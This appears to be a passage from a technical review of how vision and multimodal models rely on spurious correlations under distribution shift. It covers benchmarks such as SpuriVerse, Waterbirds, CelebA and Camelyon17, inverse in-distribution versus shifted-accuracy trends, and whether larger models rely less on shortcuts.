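Large multimodal models answer questions about images without training on the specific task, so there is no task training set to define their in-distribution accuracy. Their pretraining data are also too broad, and often undisclosed, which rules out building a matching test set. Researchers usually use accuracy on ordinary examples of the same kind of question instead, such as the easy group in CounterAnimal.

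In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations in the mistakes of a strong model, GPT-4o, which got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as probably due to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if removing the feature raised accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 correlations, such as ski poles that lead a model to answer that a walking person is skiing.

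They tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier, which include two pairs that differ mainly in size:

| Model | Ordinary questions | Generated images with the misleading feature | Original questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 73.1% | 42.6% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 78.2% | 38.1% | 31.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 79.8% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 77.6% | 42.4% | 37.9% |

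The larger Llama scored 5.2 points higher than the smaller one on ordinary questions and 4.5 points lower when the misleading feature was present. Across all 15 models, the two accuracies have a correlation of about 0.79, and a straight line fitted to the raw percentages has a slope of 1.26. Relative to that line, the larger Llama did 11 points worse than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen did about 2 points better than its smaller counterpart. Neither pair shows that size reliably helps, and the Llama pair suggests that it can hurt. The 1,240 generated images come from only 124 questions, so the sampling error on each accuracy is between 1.4 and 4.4 points, depending on how alike a model's answers are across images from the same question.

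The cases in SpuriVerse come from errors made by strong commercial models, which also filtered the cases, so the benchmark is hardest for those models. GPT-4o has among the highest scores on ordinary questions (82.7%) and ties for the lowest on the original questions (15.3%). Including it in a plot would make strong models look less robust than they are, whereas the selection effect on CounterAnimal makes small CLIP models look worse.

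Paired images give a better reference than a separate set of ordinary questions. *CounterCount* (2026) tests models on counting an attribute of a familiar subject, first in a normal image and then in one where only the count has changed. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, while human accuracy stayed near the ceiling. Most wrong answers gave the subject's usual count. Accuracy on normal images is a poor measure of vision, because a model can answer from learned facts about the subject. If larger models have learned more such facts, their accuracy on normal images could rise without any improvement in vision. Their accuracy on changed images would then fall below the line that predicts it from accuracy on normal images.

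*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also pairs each original image with an altered one, and uses the original to check that the model can answer the question. A comparison of two model sizes could keep only the questions that both models answer correctly on the original image, then compare their accuracy on the altered versions. That would separate reliance on prior knowledge from general ability without a fitted line, although it would ignore questions that only the larger model can answer. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026), multimodal models still struggle with images that deliberately violate common expectations.

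## When higher in-distribution accuracy goes with worse minority accuracy

The fitted line, the regression on size and the paired images all depend on the assumption that relying on a spurious feature lowers a network's accuracy on the shifted test data. If it doesn't, a larger network that relies more on the feature can score as well as one that relies less, and its position relative to the line doesn't show how much it relies on the feature. Before interpreting a surplus, or the lack of one, we should check that reliance lowers accuracy on that benchmark.

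### How strong the shift must be

A small calculation shows that the shift has to be fairly strong. Suppose a classifier can use two cues, the bird and the background. Each cue alone gives 84.1% accuracy in training, and their noise is independent. Adding the two cues with equal weight gives 92.1%, so standard training favours using both. Now let the background keep only a fraction $\rho$ of its training strength in the test data, with $\rho = -1$ for a full reversal. The accuracies become

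$$\text{bird only} = \Phi(1), \qquad \text{both cues} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

| Strength of the background cue in the test data | Bird only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 70% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 41% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0% | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −100% (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

When the background cue keeps 70% of its strength, the classifier that uses it loses accuracy under the shift but is still more accurate than the bird-only classifier. Across models that differ in how much they use the background, higher in-distribution accuracy would then go with higher shifted accuracy, which looks like general improvement. The bird-only classifier becomes more accurate under the shift if the cue loses more than 59% of its strength, or if the cue keeps its strength but its noise variance more than triples.

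Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a condition: outside the training distribution, the non-causal correlations with the label must reverse, or their signal must weaken enough relative to the noise. Both papers conclude that a benchmark that meets the condition does not show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), calls a benchmark "misspecified" if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted set.

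Whether Waterbirds meets the condition depends on which accuracy is used. In the example, the classifier that uses both cues scores 92.1% on the majority groups and 50.0% on the minority groups, where the background is misleading. Its average accuracy is higher than the bird-only classifier's as long as the minority groups make up less than 19% of the data.

- With the training mix (5% minority), it averages 90.0%, so in-distribution accuracy rewards reliance on the background.
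- On the raw Waterbirds test set (50% minority), it averages 71.1%, which is 13 points behind.
- On the minority groups alone, it is 34 points behind.

The test sets of CelebA and MultiNLI have nearly the same mix of groups as their training sets, so only worst-group accuracy, not average accuracy, can show whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also audited leading benchmarks for shifted data from DomainBed and *WILDS* and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They list the few that did not and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more. According to Stanford HAI, the group also applied its framework to CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern for text as well as images. The group also recommends preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line.

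For worst-group accuracy, that recommendation seems too strict. The background is fully reversed in the worst group of Waterbirds, yet the 78 networks of Izmailov and colleagues show a positive trend with an $r^2$ of 0.9, probably because they differ more in how well they recognise birds than in how much they rely on the background. Whether a linear trend appears therefore depends on the choice of models as well as on the data.

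A more direct test compares two networks of the same size that differ in how much they rely on the shortcut, such as one network before and after last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, this retraining raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 18 points while lowering its mean accuracy. Relying on the shortcut clearly lowers worst-group accuracy there, so larger models that exceed their predicted worst-group accuracy could be relying on it less. FMoW lacks a misleading shortcut, so its close linear fit between in-distribution and worst-group accuracy is weak evidence against the idea that larger networks rely less on shortcuts.

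### Inverse correlations among networks of one size

Inverse correlations can occur with real data, so accuracy on the line is not always a safe baseline. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for them on Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark with an unseen hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. For each network, they froze the backbone and retrained the last layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers under standard training.

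They also trained a more varied set. In each run, 24 last layers learned in parallel on the same frozen features $h$, with an extra penalty on pairs of classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$ that respond to the same features:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The penalty is large when two classifiers have similar gradients, so training pushes them to depend on different parts of the representation.

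Among the standard classifiers that shared a backbone, those trained for more epochs tended to have higher in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy on the new hospital. The differences were small, often within about two points for each accuracy. The varied classifiers covered a much wider range, which made the downward trend obvious. For some backbones, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

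Teney and colleagues found that the inverse trend disappeared when they plotted all ten backbones together and kept only the standard classifiers from the tenth pass. Differences between backbones hid the trend within each one, and the points formed a vertical stripe, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy and widely varying accuracy on shifted data. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same stripe on other data and no inverse trends.

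The 1,000 standard classifiers come from only ten backbones, so they provide far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Teney and colleagues claim only that inverse correlations exist in real data, and they say it is difficult to estimate how common they are. The evidence for that modest claim is good, especially since they also found inverse patterns, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. They trained standard networks on these datasets with several known methods, repeated each run with ten seeds, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. In the datasets whose names begin with WildTime, the training and test data come from different periods.

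| Dataset | Network | Relation between in-distribution and shifted performance |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | ResNet-50, fine-tuned or frozen | Inverse in both cases |
| CivilComments (worst group) | BERT-tiny, fine-tuned | Trade-off; the two accuracies usually peak at different passes |
| CivilComments (worst group) | BERT-tiny, frozen | Almost no trade-off |
| WildTime, preprint abstracts in 172 categories | BERT-tiny | Clear trade-off |
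| WildTime, yearbook portraits | Small convolutional network | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best |
| WildTime, hospital readmission | Simple network on medical codes | Mostly positive |

On CivilComments, then, the pass with the best average accuracy is not always the best one for the worst group. The Waterbirds pattern probably arises in part because the comparison includes methods that balance the groups, which, like last-layer retraining, give up in-distribution accuracy for worst-group accuracy. Under standard training alone, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues improved on both measures between one pass and 300.

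#### Model selection can hide the trade-off

Teney and colleagues blame the lack of earlier reports partly on how researchers choose models. If a study keeps only the checkpoint with the best ordinary validation accuracy, it discards every network that traded some of that accuracy for robustness. Their example is Spawrious, whose creators tuned each method for in-distribution accuracy and reported no correlation between the two accuracies. All the methods ended up with 98–99% in-distribution accuracy, a range too narrow for any trend to appear.

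That selection rule suits a developer without group labels, but it is a poor test of whether size changes reliance. Teney and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pretrained models rose above the line early in fine-tuning and returned to it by the end. A large network stopped at an earlier stage of its training curve than a small one could therefore show a surplus that the small network would also have shown at that stage.

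Plotting worst-group accuracy against in-distribution accuracy throughout each network's training would separate the effect of size from that of stopping time. If the large network has higher worst-group accuracy than the small one wherever their in-distribution accuracies overlap, stopping time cannot explain the extra worst-group accuracy. If both networks follow the same path but stop at different points, size has only changed the stopping point.

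None of these experiments varied model size, so they do not show that larger networks do better or worse than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. They do weaken Wenzel and colleagues' speculation that large pretrained models run little risk of overfitting and that choosing a smaller model is a poor way to improve accuracy on shifted data. Teney and colleagues reply that this speculation assumes in-distribution and shifted accuracy will remain positively correlated.

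Their theorem gives a reason why higher in-distribution accuracy might not improve minority accuracy. In linear regression, adding a spurious feature always lowers in-distribution loss, but it raises loss under shift if the feature's relation to the label changes enough between the two distributions. A larger backbone may represent more core and spurious features, so its loss under shift could rise or fall. However, the theorem is about the number of features, not parameters, and it does not cover a backbone whose core features improve at the same time.

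### Searching for examples on which better models do worse

A positive trend over a whole test set can coexist with a negative one over much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find such parts without group labels. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies test example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the method selects example $j$. Model $i$'s accuracy on the selected examples is

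$$acc^{s}_i = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

For a chosen subset size $S$, the method looks for the selection that makes the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and $acc^s$, both on the probit scale, as low as possible. Trying every subset is out of the question, so it lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\text{corr}\big(acc_{ID},\, acc^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

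by gradient descent. The second term keeps the subset near the required size.

They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining, starting weights and training settings. The table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
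| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, where the task is to detect any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Both can be true only if accuracy follows a very different pattern on the other 16,433 images. If overall accuracy rises by one point while accuracy on the subset falls by one, accuracy on the remaining images must rise by about 7.7 points.

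Images without abnormalities make up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so models cannot have produced the inverse trend just by giving one answer more often. The subset differs from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in some lung-lining conditions, and in the presence of support devices. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with such lung-lining conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest area.

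In PACS, by contrast, the correlation was 0.81 over all the sketches, about zero on the best selection of 60% of them, and clearly negative only on a few hundred. The size of the subset with a negative correlation therefore varies greatly between datasets, which would be surprising if the search always succeeded.

#### Does searching guarantee finding?

With tens of thousands of test examples to choose from, there will always be some subset on which more accurate models do worse by chance. Suppose 1,000 models are tested on 20,000 examples, and whether a model gets each one right is pure luck. If we keep the 10,000 examples that the models with higher in-distribution accuracy happened to get wrong slightly more often, the same models' accuracy on those examples has a correlation of about −0.93 with their in-distribution accuracy. For 1,000 new models, the expected correlation on those examples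 is zero.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models into three separate sets, one for choosing the examples, one for tuning and one for the reported correlations. The −0.60 comes from models that were not used in the selection, so chance cannot explain it. In a stricter version, they kept each architecture family on one side of the split, so that ResNets, for example, were used only for selection or only for testing. This weakened the correlation, so some of the inverse trend comes from errors that related networks share, but the conclusion did not change.

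Held-out models do not reveal why better models fail on the subset. Mislabelled test images would produce a reproducible inverse trend with no spurious feature involved. In a task with two classes, a network that recognises the true class 90% of the time will match a wrong label 10% of the time, while a network that is right 98% of the time will match it only 2% of the time. Two comparisons bear on this:

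- Random subsets of any size kept the strong positive correlation of the full set.
- Subsets made of the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, although wrong labels should be common among them.

Wrong labels are also unlikely to dominate 77% of a test set. But label errors or ambiguous drawings could account for a good part of the 250 sketches from PACS.

#### Using the subsets to study size

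The obvious way to test the effect of size on these subsets is to fit a separate, negatively sloped line to each one and check whether larger networks' accuracy falls less than the line predicts. As with CounterAnimal, the result depends on which models selected the examples, because larger networks make different mistakes from the small ones used for selection. Researchers would have to select examples once with small networks and once with large ones, and trust only a surplus over the line that appears both times.

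The published experiments do not isolate the effect of model size, because their models differ in many ways at once. The inverse trend between in-distribution and minority accuracy therefore shows that in-distribution accuracy can predict accuracy on parts of a test set poorly, whatever the size of the network.

When the researchers tested models that match images to text descriptions, without training them on the task, accuracy on the selected examples instead rose with in-distribution accuracy on all five image datasets they list, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against taking this as robustness, since neither test set resembles such a model's training data more than the other does, or the model may have seen both in training. The result also means that a subset on which fine-tuned networks show the inverse pattern is a poor test for comparing sizes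 of CLIP.

### Noisy labels and curved trends

Sanyal and colleagues found that noise in the training data can also turn the trend negative when combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that carry no information about the label. In a simple version of the mechanism, a network fits a mislabelled image. Nothing about the bird supports the wrong label, so the network has to use something peculiar to that image. It ends up with many small weights on irrelevant features. Their effects mostly cancel on ordinary test data, but they can add up under a shift that moves many of those features in the same direction.

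Suppose a small network has a core signal of 2 with noise of variance 1 and ignores the nuisance features, so its accuracy is 97.7% with or without the shift. A larger network has a stronger core signal of 2.4 with the same noise, but it also puts a weight of 0.025 on each of 400 nuisance features with variance 1. Its in-distribution accuracy is higher, at 98.4%. If the shift moves every nuisance feature by a tenth of a standard deviation in the harmful direction, the larger network's accuracy falls to 89.5%, about eight points below the small network's.

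Larger networks are more likely to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Pham and colleagues trained all their networks to nearly 100% training accuracy, and Waterbirds has some wrong labels. If a series of increasingly large models falls below the line, label noise might therefore be the cause. Repeating the series with the corrected Waterbirds labels would test this. If the shortfall disappeared, the wrong labels would explain it, rather than the extra parameters.

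The relation between majority and minority accuracy can also curve without reversing. Liang and colleagues found that their Waterbirds models fell on a curve, which they call a "moon", even after the probit transform. At the lower end of the curve, minority accuracy rises little or not at all as majority accuracy improves, and higher up it rises quickly. The shape persisted across architectures, training settings, training lengths and degrees of imbalance. In controlled experiments, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data made the relation more curved. Teney and colleagues interpret the same plots as having a turning point between a negative and a positive trend.

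A straight line fitted to such a curve can credit size with a surplus, so adding a squared term to the regression from the previous section is a cheap check:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{WGA}_i) = \alpha_f + \beta_1\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}_i) + \beta_2\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}_i)\big]^2 + \gamma \log_2 P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If $\gamma$, the effect of doubling the parameters, falls to zero when $\beta_2$ is included, the surplus came from the curve. This check needs baseline networks of similar size across the whole range of accuracies, because otherwise size and curvature are too closely correlated to separate.

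When researchers can build the training set, as with Waterbirds, they can also train the same series of model sizes on a version with evenly mixed backgrounds. The background then has no relation to the label, so relying on it less cannot produce a surplus. Any remaining surplus is an estimate of the method's error.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Even if a gain in worst-group accuracy beyond the predicted level is real on one benchmark, it may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, by Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, compared how benchmarks rank training methods, using worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues. The rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++, which shows objects in various contexts, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst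 on NICO++. Worst-group accuracy varied about equally between methods on Waterbirds and NICO++, so a ceiling on one of them does not explain the disagreement.

Bell and colleagues then set three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And a benchmark should agree most with those in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they trained one network in the standard way (ERM) and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size (RW), and compared how well the two explain the worst test group:

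$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{images}, M_{RW})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{images}, M_{ERM})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the researchers strengthened the link between bird and background and fell when they replaced the background with plain grey. The table gives their results for benchmarks from earlier sections. The two middle columns are standard deviations in points. The last column is the rate at which a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as their $K$ differs more from its own, so higher is better.

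| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups, standard training | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

MultiNLI fails the third requirement. Its groups differ in accuracy, but discouraging the use of negation words does not help the network with the worst group, which suggests this group is hard for other reasons. This fits Yang and colleagues' decision to classify MultiNLI under attribute imbalance. The four text networks that closely followed the MultiNLI line are therefore better evidence about general improvement than about reliance on a shortcut. Waterbirds and CelebA do well on all three requirements.

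Bell and colleagues ranked training methods, not model sizes, and computed $K$ with one image network (a ResNet-50) and one text network (BERT). Because $K$ depends on the model, one could compute it for each network in a size series. A decline with size would be direct evidence that larger networks rely less on the background. But group weights lose most of their effect once a network fits all its training data, so $K$ could fall towards zero in a large network that still relies on the background. Balanced last-layer retraining on held-out data would be a safer way to compute the numerator.

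They advise practitioners to measure $K$ on their own problem and pick a method using the benchmark with the most similar value. The same approach suits choosing a model size. Averaging surpluses over Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI would mix benchmarks where the shortcut dominates with one where it hardly matters. A developer whose problem resembles CelebA should check how larger networks perform on CelebA, with enough test images of the rare group to measure it.
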